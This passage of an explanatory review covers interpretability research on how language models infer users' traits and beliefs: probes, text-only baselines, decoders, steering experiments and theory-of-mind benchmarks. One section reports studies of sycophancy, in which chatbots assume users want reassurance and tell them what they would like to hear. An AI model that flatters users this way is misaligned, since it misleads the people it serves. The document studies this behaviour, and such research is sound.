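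In the third kind of chat, users stated one identity but had interests stereotypical of another. For example, a man might be keen on clothing design. Stating a trait reduced the effect of the stereotypes but did not remove it. In Gemma, when users said they were white or non-binary, or when their interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic, the probe predicted the group that matched their interests (56 to 74 per cent of chats) more often than the group they had named (24 to 39 per cent). Llama's probe was less affected by the stereotypes, but it still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of chats.

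This is poor reasoning, because plenty of men design clothes and very few people misstate their gender in passing, so the statement should count for much more than the hobby. The result also fits poorly with the idea that these models keep a structured state of the user. If a model stored "says he is a man" and "likes clothing design" as separate entries, adding the second should not erase the first. The probe's readings look more like a running total of associations, in which six rounds of hints can outweigh one plain statement.

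But when users who had not stated a trait asked the models for it directly, the models mentioned the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers. The stereotypes were more visible in answers to indirect requests. For example, after a chat about stereotypically Asian interests, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

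A small project, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, found a similar gap in Llama-3.2-3B. Probes trained on TalkTuner's chats identified the user's age group with up to 95 per cent accuracy, but the model mostly answered "child" when asked directly. This tendency may be specific to the Llama family or to these probes, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that their probes also drifted towards "child" in neutral chats with Llama and Gemma.

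They also tried to correct the readings by steering the activations. Steering towards the group the user had named worked well. By the end of the chat, the model ranked that group most likely in more than 77 per cent of conversations. Steering too hard, though, reduced the answer to repetitions of the group's name. For users who had stated nothing, they steered towards "no information". This mostly failed, and answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. A probe can evidently learn to recognise the absence of information without finding a direction that removes information.

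### How much do the words give away?

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the text-only floor into a formula and pairs it with a ceiling. Let T be the trait, I everything the model received (here the whole chat) and O some restricted description of it, such as a count of its words. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is how much the trait varies between users, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much of that variation remains, on average, once O is known. The floor is therefore the share of the variation that the restricted description can explain, and the ceiling is the share that the full input can explain. The gap between them is the *headroom*. A probe with score R² recovers this fraction of it:

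U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.6 and the floor is also 0.6, U is zero because the probe does no better than the word counts. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the same score gives a U of 0.83, which is a strong result. Headroom can disappear because the wording gives the trait away, which raises the floor to the ceiling. It can also disappear when the text barely reveals the trait, as when a user types only "thanks", because the ceiling then drops to the floor.

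A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about this particular user than the text does. The floor measures what a simple classifier can learn from the surface of the text using only the probe's training examples. If the probe performs better than the floor, the improvement has to come from the model's pretraining knowledge or its computation.

Garg applied this to TalkTuner's published chats, using accuracy instead of R² because the traits are categories. His classifier used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short letter sequences, without a language model.

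| Trait | Chance | Text-only floor | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor when trained on GPT-3.5's chats and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A classifier that only counts words and letters predicts users' traits about as well as probes that read the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model. Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of this classifier's score, the floor, and every control probe scores below it. The floor is just as high (0.91 to 0.98) when the classifier sees only the user's turns, so its performance doesn't depend on the chatbot's replies. Floors this high leave at most 0.08 of headroom, which is too little for U to be much use.

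In the last column, where different models wrote the training and test chats, the floor drops to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the writing style of the model that played the user, but his other figures suggest that this part is small. For gender, a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's chats alone scores only 0.77, and training on GPT-3.5's chats instead barely lowers that score. The score is low mainly because the users Llama-2-Chat plays reveal their gender less clearly. The switch lowers the score by about five points for age and seven for socioeconomic status. Most of the cues carry over between the two models, probably because both rely on the same stereotypes.

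Under this method, some probes still score well above what the text alone gives. Other researchers had reported that Llama-2 represents where places are in the world. The spelling of place names alone gives a floor of 0.61, and the probe on the largest model scores 0.91, which covers 77 per cent of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. In another study, probes for whether a statement is true were trained on comparisons between numbers and scored 0.97 on translations from Spanish, while a word-count classifier trained and tested the same way scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

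Garg argues that TalkTuner's probe scores can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. The role-players wrote their messages to reflect the traits, so the wording revealed them by design. The age probe would therefore score 0.98 on these chats whether or not the model had worked out the user's age.

### Harder tests

A proper test needs data in which simple word counts do not reveal the trait but a knowledgeable reader could infer it. For example, a classifier that has never seen the phrase "hook turn" in training can't use it, while a language model may know from pretraining where people make such turns. Garg says that a proper test needs data in which the wording does not cue the trait, but taken literally this would leave the model with no evidence, since the wording is all it has.

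The histories that Zaman and Garimella collected look suitable for testing probes on country and, to a lesser extent, gender, because Llama-3.3-70B predicted these traits much better than simple features did. An experimenter could train probes on a model's activations as it answers these users' ordinary questions, train a word-count classifier on the same users, and compare the two on users left out of training. Age would be a poor choice because simple features predicted it almost as well as the language model did.

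In the follow-up to TalkTuner, Chen and colleagues applied probes trained on synthetic chats, without further training, to comments by real Reddit users who had stated their gender. The probes identified gender correctly 89.5 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, because the style of a role-playing model can't help the probes classify human writing. But comments often contain phrases like "my wife", and the study doesn't compare the probes with a classifier trained on word counts from the same chats. If that classifier also reached nearly 90 per cent, the result would add little.

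The two studies that trained probes on explicit statements provide stronger evidence. A word-count classifier trained only on introductions cannot connect miso soup with Asian users, so it should do no better than chance on the hints. Nobody seems to have run that comparison, but a rise from 7.4 to 98.8 per cent would be hard to explain by word counts, so the associations must come from the model.

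A trait read from the activations need not be the user's. "Miso soup" may push the activations towards "Asian" whoever is eating it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti guarded against this for stated traits by including sentences that mention neighbours, and their probes distinguished the user's traits from the neighbours' even in sentences like "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy". A similar test for hinted traits could have the user mention a neighbour who loves miso soup. If the probe still classified the user as Asian, it would be detecting the topic of the conversation.

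TalkTuner's steering result answers part of Garg's objection. His word-count baseline concerns how well a trait can be predicted, whereas steering tests whether the direction the probe found affects the reply. Steering changes the reply while the wording of the chat stays the same, so word counts can't explain the change.

It is less certain what the direction represents. An age vector, like the veterinary vector in the Biscuit example, might change only the style of the reply. The rising prices in the follow-up are harder to explain by style, but a general push towards luxury would also produce them. The guesses about Luna and Max are the most relevant evidence because they concern the user, but a vector that made all female names more likely would have the same effect. To rule this out, an experimenter could also ask the steered model to guess the neighbour's name. If the vector changes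 the model's estimate of the user, only the user's name should change.

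## Does the model act on what it has inferred about the user?

Researchers scored the TalkTuner probes on whether they matched the user's traits. To explain how a chatbot behaves, probes should instead be scored on whether they match what the model has inferred about the user, including its mistakes. Suppose a retired nurse who writes like a worried teenager asks about heart murmurs. If the chatbot infers that she is a teenager, it will explain them as it would to a teenager. A probe that detects "retired nurse" in the activations would identify her correctly but fail to explain the reply, because it has picked up a faint clue that doesn't influence what the chatbot writes.

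Asking a model what it has inferred about a user often fails. Chatbots often decline to guess, and the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested almost never mentioned, when asked, the stereotypes that shaped their other answers. Researchers can instead work out the assumption from what the model does next. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research lab Transluce, calls an assumption identified this way a *revealed belief*. In the study's example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model that answers in euros has assumed that the user is French, although nobody asked where the user lives.

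### Measuring a revealed belief

To measure a revealed belief, Choi and colleagues add a follow-up request to the chat and let the model answer it. The request depends on the trait without mentioning it. For gender, it might be a question about what to wear to a friend's wedding. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the answer and picks from a list the value that the answer takes for granted, with "none of the above" as an option. The order of the list could affect its choice, so it repeats the judgement with the options shuffled. The estimate for a value a, such as "female", is

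P(a) = the judge's probability for a, averaged over answers and orderings

and the revealed belief is the value with the highest estimate. If the answer recommends a dress, that counts towards "female".

Many follow-up requests biased the answer. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real chats, they found only two requests that worked, a Wikipedia-style biography box and an obituary, and these worked only for gender and only in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They kept a chat only if both requests produced the same gender. This agreement matters because a tendency specific to one kind of request can easily be mistaken for a belief about the user.

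### Training a decoder to read the assumptions

The researchers then trained a decoder with LatentQA, a method that translates activations into ordinary language. They generated training examples for 80 traits, each pairing an instruction that reveals a trait, such as that the user exercises a few times a month, with a question whose answer should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat per day. They discarded examples if Llama's answer did not reveal the trait or if the instruction did not make the trait more probable than usual. The second filter was needed because Llama, for instance, gives a high probability to users being American unless something suggests otherwise. The filtering left 78,964 examples for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

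The decoder starts as a copy of the Llama model it is meant to read. The researchers save Llama's activations on the user's question, insert them into the copy at a row of placeholder tokens, and follow them with a plain question, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. Training adjusts the copy to minimise

loss = −log P(correct answer | question, activations)

The saved activations come from the question about calories, not from the instruction. The wording of that question reveals little about how often the user exercises, so the decoder has to rely on what Llama carried forward from the instruction.

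The researchers say a good decoder should pass two tests. The first is *consistency*, which means that its readings match the revealed beliefs. The second is *control*, which means that changing the activations until the reading changes also changes the model's later answers to match. They concede that a decoder could pass both tests without having found the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not be well defined.

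The test on real conversations used PRISM, a collection of chats whose participants had completed a survey about themselves. The decoder got the participant's gender right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking Llama directly. Neither score is impressive, since guessing at random between male and female would be right about half the time. But the decoder agreed with Llama's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the participants' actual genders. It therefore predicts Llama's assumptions better than it predicts participants' actual genders, as intended. The 73 per cent is less impressive if Llama assumed the same gender for most participants. For example, if Llama took 70 per cent of them for men, a decoder that always answered "male" would agree with it 70 per cent of the time.

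With the larger Llama, the decoder's answer matched the participant's gender 47 per cent of the time. When the model was asked directly, its answer matched 26 per cent of the time if it could answer freely and 6 per cent if the question was multiple-choice. Scores so far below half suggest that the larger model often avoided giving a definite answer. Choi and colleagues think direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

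### Why one layer was enough to read but not to steer

To test whether the decoded information controls Llama's output, the researchers used short self-descriptions, such as one from a user who cannot start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. They adjusted Llama's activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more confident of a new value, such as another country. Then they put the adjusted activations back into Llama and checked what it wrote about the user.

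One decoder read the activations at every layer, and adjusting them through it moved Llama's answers to the new value for most of the changes tried. Another decoder read only layer 15, near the middle of the network. It read traits about as well, but adjusting the activations through it affected Llama's answers much less, even though its readings changed as planned.

Choi and colleagues report this gap without explaining it. One possibility is that the other layers hold copies of the information. Attention heads in the early layers would still find the kimchi, and the model could work out "Korean" again. Another possibility is that the procedure, with thousands of numbers to change, found a pattern that makes the decoder output "French" but has no meaning in Llama. A further experiment favours this second explanation. The team also trained a decoder on the numbers that attention heads in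 every layer use to look up and copy information. It too was good at reading the information but bad at steering the model, which would be surprising if untouched copies in other layers were the whole problem.

The team also intervened without using the decoder. They searched Llama for individual *neurons*, single units within its layers, that strongly influenced which country it assigned to the user, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they increased the activity of the French neurons, Llama became more likely to write that the user was from France, and both decoders' readings shifted with it. This is the study's best evidence that the decoder reads something Llama acts on, because the decoder played no part in choosing the neurons and had not been trained on such changes.

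### A user in 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one representation for both reading and steering. They chose 13 traits, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user of each chat. They reworded the questions, rotated the options and averaged the model's probabilities across these versions. Because the results come from asking the model, they measure its stated beliefs rather than those revealed by its behavior.

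The method uses two copies of the same model with fixed weights. The *teacher* reads the chat. The *student* sees a question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high, but never sees the chat. A matrix A compresses the teacher's activations at the end of the chat from 4,096 values to 128, and a matrix B adds the result to the student's activations at the same layer:

v = A h(teacher)

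new h(student) = old h(student) + B v

Training adjusts only A and B. The aim is for the student to give the same probabilities that the model gives when it has both the chat and the question. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = Σ b(value) × log(b(value) / s(value))

averaged over chats and traits, where b is the model's probability with the chat and s is the student's. Suppose that the model, having read the chat, gives 0.7 to low income, 0.2 to middle and 0.1 to high. A student that gives a third to each has a loss of about 0.30. If v moves the student to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.09, and it reaches zero when the two sets match. Since the student never sees the chat, anything it learns about this particular user has to come through the 128 numbers.

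The researchers trained the matrices on three models, using real chats and a large set of adversarial prompts. The compression lost little information. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the 128 numbers recovered the model's stated beliefs with an average F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes on the full activations and 0.32 for probes on random vectors.

To steer a trait, they computed the difference between two groups' averages on v, instead of on the full activations as in ordinary steering, and added it through B. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer about the trait, compared with ordinary steering and with a random push of the same size.

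| Model | Steering through the 128 numbers | Ordinary steering | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method, because training had tuned B to influence the answers to these same multiple-choice questions, while ordinary steering involved no such training. The high figure for Llama shows that the researchers can effectively change the model's answers about its user, but not whether the model uses that information when nobody asks about the user. In a few examples, the same steering changed a story's protagonist or the film the model recommended, but the researchers did not measure how often this happens. They also found that the model's estimate of a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

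*Reading Between the Prompts* trained its probes on users who state their traits, a practice Holmov and colleagues then tested. They placed sentences such as "I don't have much money" before everyday tasks and trained probes on the activations. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural chats, where random guessing would get about 0.34. The drop was similar in the other two models.

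Part of the drop could come from the labels. In the artificial examples, the correct answer is what the user stated, while in the natural chats it is what the model answered when asked. But probes trained on natural chats transferred much better to explicit statements, despite the same change of labels in reverse. In Llama they scored 0.70 on natural chats and 0.72 on explicit statements, although in Qwen3 they fell from 0.72 to 0.58. A model's internal state may therefore be rather different after reading "I don't have much money" than after inferring the same thing from a long chat about bills. Probes trained on users' introductions may be less informative about ordinary conversations than their scores suggest.

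### Assuming that users want reassurance

For many replies, the user's gender or income matters less than what the user wants. A person who asks "Did I do something wrong?" may want an honest opinion or comfort. Chatbots tend to offer comfort, which is one form of *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose that models do this because they wrongly assume that users want reassurance.

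The *Verbalized Assumptions* method prompts the model to describe the user before it replies. In one version, the model lists its three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. In another, it scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as how much they seek validation, how much they seek information and how likely they are to be right.

They applied the open version to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers had behaved badly. The phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs and 27 per cent of Gemini's. On ordinary chats, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

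The assumption would be reasonable if one person were asking another. Cheng and colleagues showed people questions phrased to seek reassurance. Participants thought the asker wanted esteem or emotional support in 94 per cent of cases when the question was for another person, but expected such support in only 58 per cent when they imagined putting the question to an AI. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68 and 54 per cent. The researchers attribute the models' assumptions to training on conversations between people. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on different conversations.

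To test whether the assumptions cause sycophancy, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Pushing towards "seeks emotional support" made the replies more emotionally validating, and pushing away made them less so. Steering directly against sycophancy reduced it by a similar amount but did more harm to the general quality of the replies. Quality, as rated by a separate model, fell by more than 50 per cent at worst, compared with about 10 per cent when steering the assumptions.

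The effects were weaker where substance mattered more than tone. Steering had only a small effect on whether the model accepted a flawed premise, and weak, inconsistent effects on whether it gave in to a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. Cheng and colleagues suggest that steering cannot supply missing knowledge. But the same pattern would appear if the directions mainly controlled how warmly the model writes. Pushing towards "seeks objectivity" made replies more hedged and indirect, which fits the second explanation because hedging is typical of a detached tone but doesn't suit a user who wants a straight assessment.

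A better check is whether the steered model also describes the user differently. The model's stated assumption about the user shifted in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 15 of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter one. In those cases the steering direction affects the model's assumption about the user as well as the tone of the reply, but in the rest it may affect only the tone.

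The models were also slow to change their assumptions. In simulated chats, a user began by seeking validation and switched halfway to wanting objective advice, stating the current goal in every message. By the end, the models still scored this user 0.39 higher on seeking validation than a user who had wanted objective advice throughout. The gap was 0.20 when the user switched in the other direction. The models adjusted more readily when the user stopped wanting emotional support.

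Evidence from everyday use fits the idea that models act on what they infer. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of people's real conversations with a language model. Access to the earlier conversation made four of five models more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed user profile in the model's memory had the largest effect. In political explanations, models echoed users' views more only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. A general tendency to become more agreeable in long chats would not produce this pattern, but imitating the slant of the user's wording might, because conversations that reveal a person's politics also contain more political language to imitate.

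### The missing text-only floor

None of the three studies that examined activations reports a text-only floor, meaning how accurate the same predictions would be from the text alone. Choi and colleagues compared their decoder with linear probes and direct questions, Holmov and colleagues used random vectors and full activations, and Cheng and colleagues compared probes across models and datasets. The floor could be high in each case, since a person could easily guess from the text which country Llama will assign to a user who loves kimchi jjigae.

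Another concern about decoders is that they could reconstruct the user's words from the activations and answer from those, as anyone who had read the chat could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this possibility. The researchers trained a separate model to turn activations back into text and had another model answer questions from that text alone. They conclude that, for at least one task, a decoder needs no privileged knowledge, meaning information about the model's own processing that is not in its input.

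This objection applies especially to Transluce's decoder because the decoder is a copy of the model it reads. If it reconstructed a PRISM chat and guessed the participant's gender, it would tend to make the same guess as Llama, and so match Llama's revealed belief without having read that belief from the activations. The comparison with direct questions is some evidence against this, since Llama answered those from the full text and did worse than the decoder. But the decoder had also trained on thousands of questions about users. A fair comparison would train a second copy of Llama on the same questions and give it the text of the chat instead of the activations.

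The probes for verbalized assumptions raise a similar doubt. Probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama predicted that model's own stated assumptions with an average AUC of 0.72, but predicted GPT-4o's with 0.78 and the larger Llama's with 0.81. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the small model's poor descriptions of users, and human annotators did rate the larger models' assumptions as closer to their own. But a probe that predicts other models' assumptions better than those of the model it was trained on may be detecting what any good reader would notice in the message.

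The steering results still hold given this objection, as TalkTuner's did. Together with the French neurons, they are reasonable evidence that these models use some of what they infer about a user. They are much weaker evidence of how rich those inferences are.

### The default user and the single axis

In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the 128-number vectors for different users pointed in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity to the mean vector was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Roughly a fifth of a vector's squared length (1 − 0.9²) therefore lies outside the common direction, and only that part distinguishes one user from another.

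The researchers call the mean vector the *default user*. Their probes classify it as a middle-income European man with no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions, though only the prediction about intentions was confident. The researchers think the chats in their data probably shaped this default. Activations also tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, so part of the mean vector may have nothing to do with users. The default also depends on how it is measured. The probes classify Llama 3.1's default user as male, but when Choi and colleagues asked the model for a story about the user, it wrote about a woman.

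The traits were also entangled. In Llama, steering one trait changed the model's answers about the other 12 traits 37 per cent of the time on average. Some of this is sensible, since people with higher incomes are more likely to have been to university. But four of the traits (good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of its mistakes and a friendly manner) lay almost on a single axis, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between their directions. Real people can easily have some of these traits without the others. A doctor who distrusts chatbots and is curt with them may have excellent intentions, and a fraudster may be friendly. The shared axis is closer to a rating of how difficult the user is than to a representation of four separate traits.

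The choice of data may have exaggerated this. More than half of the texts were adversarial prompts, in which hostility, distrust and bad intentions probably occur together far more often than in ordinary chats. With few polite sceptics among the examples, the averages for these traits would be close together even if the model could tell them apart.

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports a more detailed representation of the user. It divides what a model represents about a user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with its own subcategories, and finds that these occupy coherent subspaces of a few dimensions each, with no single generic direction for the user. A model could therefore distinguish, say, a worried user from an angry one. These subspaces are still far from representing a whole person, although a few dimensions can summarise a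 good deal.

Methods designed to extract a summary of the user will tend to find one. Holmov and colleagues trained their 128 numbers on questions about 13 traits, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on nine scores, and Transluce's decoder mostly learned to name the value of a trait. Nobody asked these models what a user mistakenly believed or how the user would take an unwelcome answer, so the studies could have missed any structured state or simulation the models had.

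## Do models keep track of what a person believes and knows?

To predict what Biscuit's owner will do, a chatbot has to keep the owner's mistaken belief about grade 3 separate from the facts, as a structured state would. Psychologists have tested children for this ability since the 1980s, and researchers now give language models similar tests.

In one version of the *false-belief task*, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes home, where does he think the wine is? The right answer is the garage. In a control version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right answer is the fridge. Without the control, a model that always named the first location would get a perfect score.

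### How recent models do

Recent models answer questions about a character's false beliefs almost perfectly. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, what a character who had not seen a switch take place believed. They were right 99.7 per cent of the time.

His main test was harder because the models had to act on what a teammate believed. In a text game, the model's team scores a point if its teammate correctly names what is in a container. Suppose the teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room, and an opponent swaps the apple for a ball. The model can tell the teammate about the ball, which loses the team half a point, or pass. If the teammate's belief is out of date, as it is here, telling earns half a point overall and passing earns nothing. If the belief is still correct, passing earns a full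 point and telling earns only half.

Ackerman gave the game to 28 models released since May 2024 and to ten people. The best models were nearly perfect when they could write out their reasoning first. When models had to act immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the newest models matched the human players at judging what others believed.

Some models may have relied on a shortcut, such as telling anyone who has left the room. This rule fails when a teammate leaves and nothing changes afterwards, because the teammate's belief is still correct and they need no help. In a follow-up with models that had at least partly succeeded, average accuracy without written reasoning was 89.3 per cent on scenarios where the rule works and 64.3 per cent on those where it fails (guessing would score 50). When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the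 lower figure rose to 97.4 per cent. The models therefore understood the game but had difficulty turning the story into beliefs they could act on, even though they could state those beliefs when asked.

Other evidence suggests that the more successful models did track beliefs. Adding events that changed what someone knew or believed made these models less accurate, while adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect. But without written reasoning, no model was much better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. People did about equally well at recognising this and at tracking what others believed. If the models understood others by analogy with themselves, one would expect them to recognise their own ignorance more easily than someone else's.

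*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two copies of a model could coordinate without communicating. Each copy has a profession, and both must pick the same word from a list of four. Suppose one copy is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "herbs" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows the other's job, the chef should pick "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, both should fall back on "house".

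Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's job. When only one player knew, most of the other 13 models succeeded in 20 to 30 per cent of games. They usually failed because the better-informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither knew, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Gemini may have had an advantage, since it also generated the scenarios. Most of the other models were much smaller.

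*Functional* theory of mind roughly means acting on what others believe, and *literal* theory of mind means answering questions about what they believe. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out physical tasks, reports that Gemini-Pro averaged 63.3 per cent on the literal part of its hard set but 6.7 per cent on the functional part. On the standard set, the functional score was higher (39.2 per cent, against 27.5 per cent for literal). The 6.7 per cent is hard to interpret because poor planning could also lower a functional score. Stronger models released since these studies may do better.

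### Early successes and altered stories

The debate began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. For a later version of his study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares to the performance of six-year-old children.

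Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that small changes to a story could make a model fail. In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task, but after changes like this it often still answered that the person held the false belief.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave people and models a wider set of tests, and GPT-4 performed at or above the human level, including on false beliefs. Later that year, researchers released ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a model is likely to get wrong. On some sets of its stories, GPT-4o scored 9 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored zero. Because the program looks for failures, these worst-case scores are weak evidence of how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

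### How much can a model learn from text alone?

Children may learn about other people's beliefs partly from hearing people talk about beliefs. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate how far language statistics, or which words tend to appear together, could explain human performance in reasoning about false beliefs.

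They tested 41 openly available models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5) on 192 passages, made up of 12 stories in 16 versions each. David and Marta's wine is one of the stories. The versions differed in whether David saw the move, in the order in which the passage mentioned the two locations, and in whether it ended with his belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or his action ("David looks for the wine in the"). Instead of asking a question, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next word:

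log odds = log P("garage") − log P("fridge")

The result should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it.

By this measure, the models were right 56.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, reached 74.5 per cent. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably with what the character knew. Each tenfold increase in size added about 8 percentage points of accuracy, while the amount of training text and tuning for chat made no clear difference. In an earlier experiment, 613 people each completed one passage, and about 82.7 per cent were right.

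The researchers then tried to predict people's answers from each model's log odds. For all 41 models, the predictions improved when the researchers also took into account whether the character had seen the move. Language statistics therefore did not fully explain people's answers, which depended on what the character knew in a way that none of the models captured.

Both people and models were also more likely to choose the old location when the last sentence of the passage used "thinks" rather than "looks for", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. Language statistics could therefore explain how people respond to the word "thinks", but not how strongly they respond to what David has seen. A model that favours the old location after "thinks" will also get some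 false-belief questions right without working out who saw what.

The study establishes a gap between people and these particular models, which are small by current standards and had to answer without reasoning first. A few larger models, most with about 70 billion weights, did no better, scoring between 57.8 and 73.4 per cent. Newer chatbots do well on similar questions, but their developers also train them extensively on how to respond to people, so their success doesn't settle whether text alone is enough.

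### Stating a belief and predicting an action

A personal assistant might recognise that its user is unaware of a risk but fail to predict that the user will therefore take it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measures this gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

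| Model | Knows whether Mary is aware | Predicts her action | Judges her action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o's score of 15.3 per cent is too low to be the result of random mistakes. Its answers seem to be based on what the reader knows rather than what Mary knows, though it may also be treating "reasonable" as meaning a good idea given the facts.

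Encouraging the model to think step by step did not always help. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox and does not know that a venomous snake is hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away. Story conventions may contribute to this kind of error. A venomous snake mentioned in a story usually matters to the plot, so a good predictor of fiction might expect the neighbour to find out.

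Reminding models of their own answer about the character's awareness helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent at predicting actions and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent at judging them. GPT-4o also improved at both, but still judged only 42.2 per cent of actions correctly.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found the same pattern in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters' awareness 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly predicted their actions only 28.9 per cent of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy in predicting actions to 63.2 per cent. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1 and 38.5 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark, so the exact numbers must depend a good deal on how researchers present and score the questions.

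Showing Llama solved examples also raised its accuracy at predicting actions, to 66.0 per cent, but lowered its accuracy at judging them from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. The examples may have changed which kind of answer the model tended to give without improving its understanding of the characters. On a benchmark about how beliefs and feelings change over time, the best of the three models answered only 42.2 per cent of the questions correctly, even when given tables of each character's mental states.

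### When the user holds the false belief

A chatbot also has to deal with its user's false beliefs. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argued that research on theory of mind had overlooked the more basic ability to distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact. Their benchmark, KaBLE, contains 13,000 questions, some about beliefs the user has just stated.

For example, a user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The correct answer is 10 per cent, even though the belief is a myth. James Zou, one of the benchmark's creators, says in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that ChatGPT instead asks for clarification and points out that the idea is wrong.

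The final version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), those released since May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, only slightly less than the 38.6 per cent drop in older models. For a third person's beliefs ("Mary believes that..."), the drop shrank from 15.5 per cent in older models to 1.6 per cent in newer ones.

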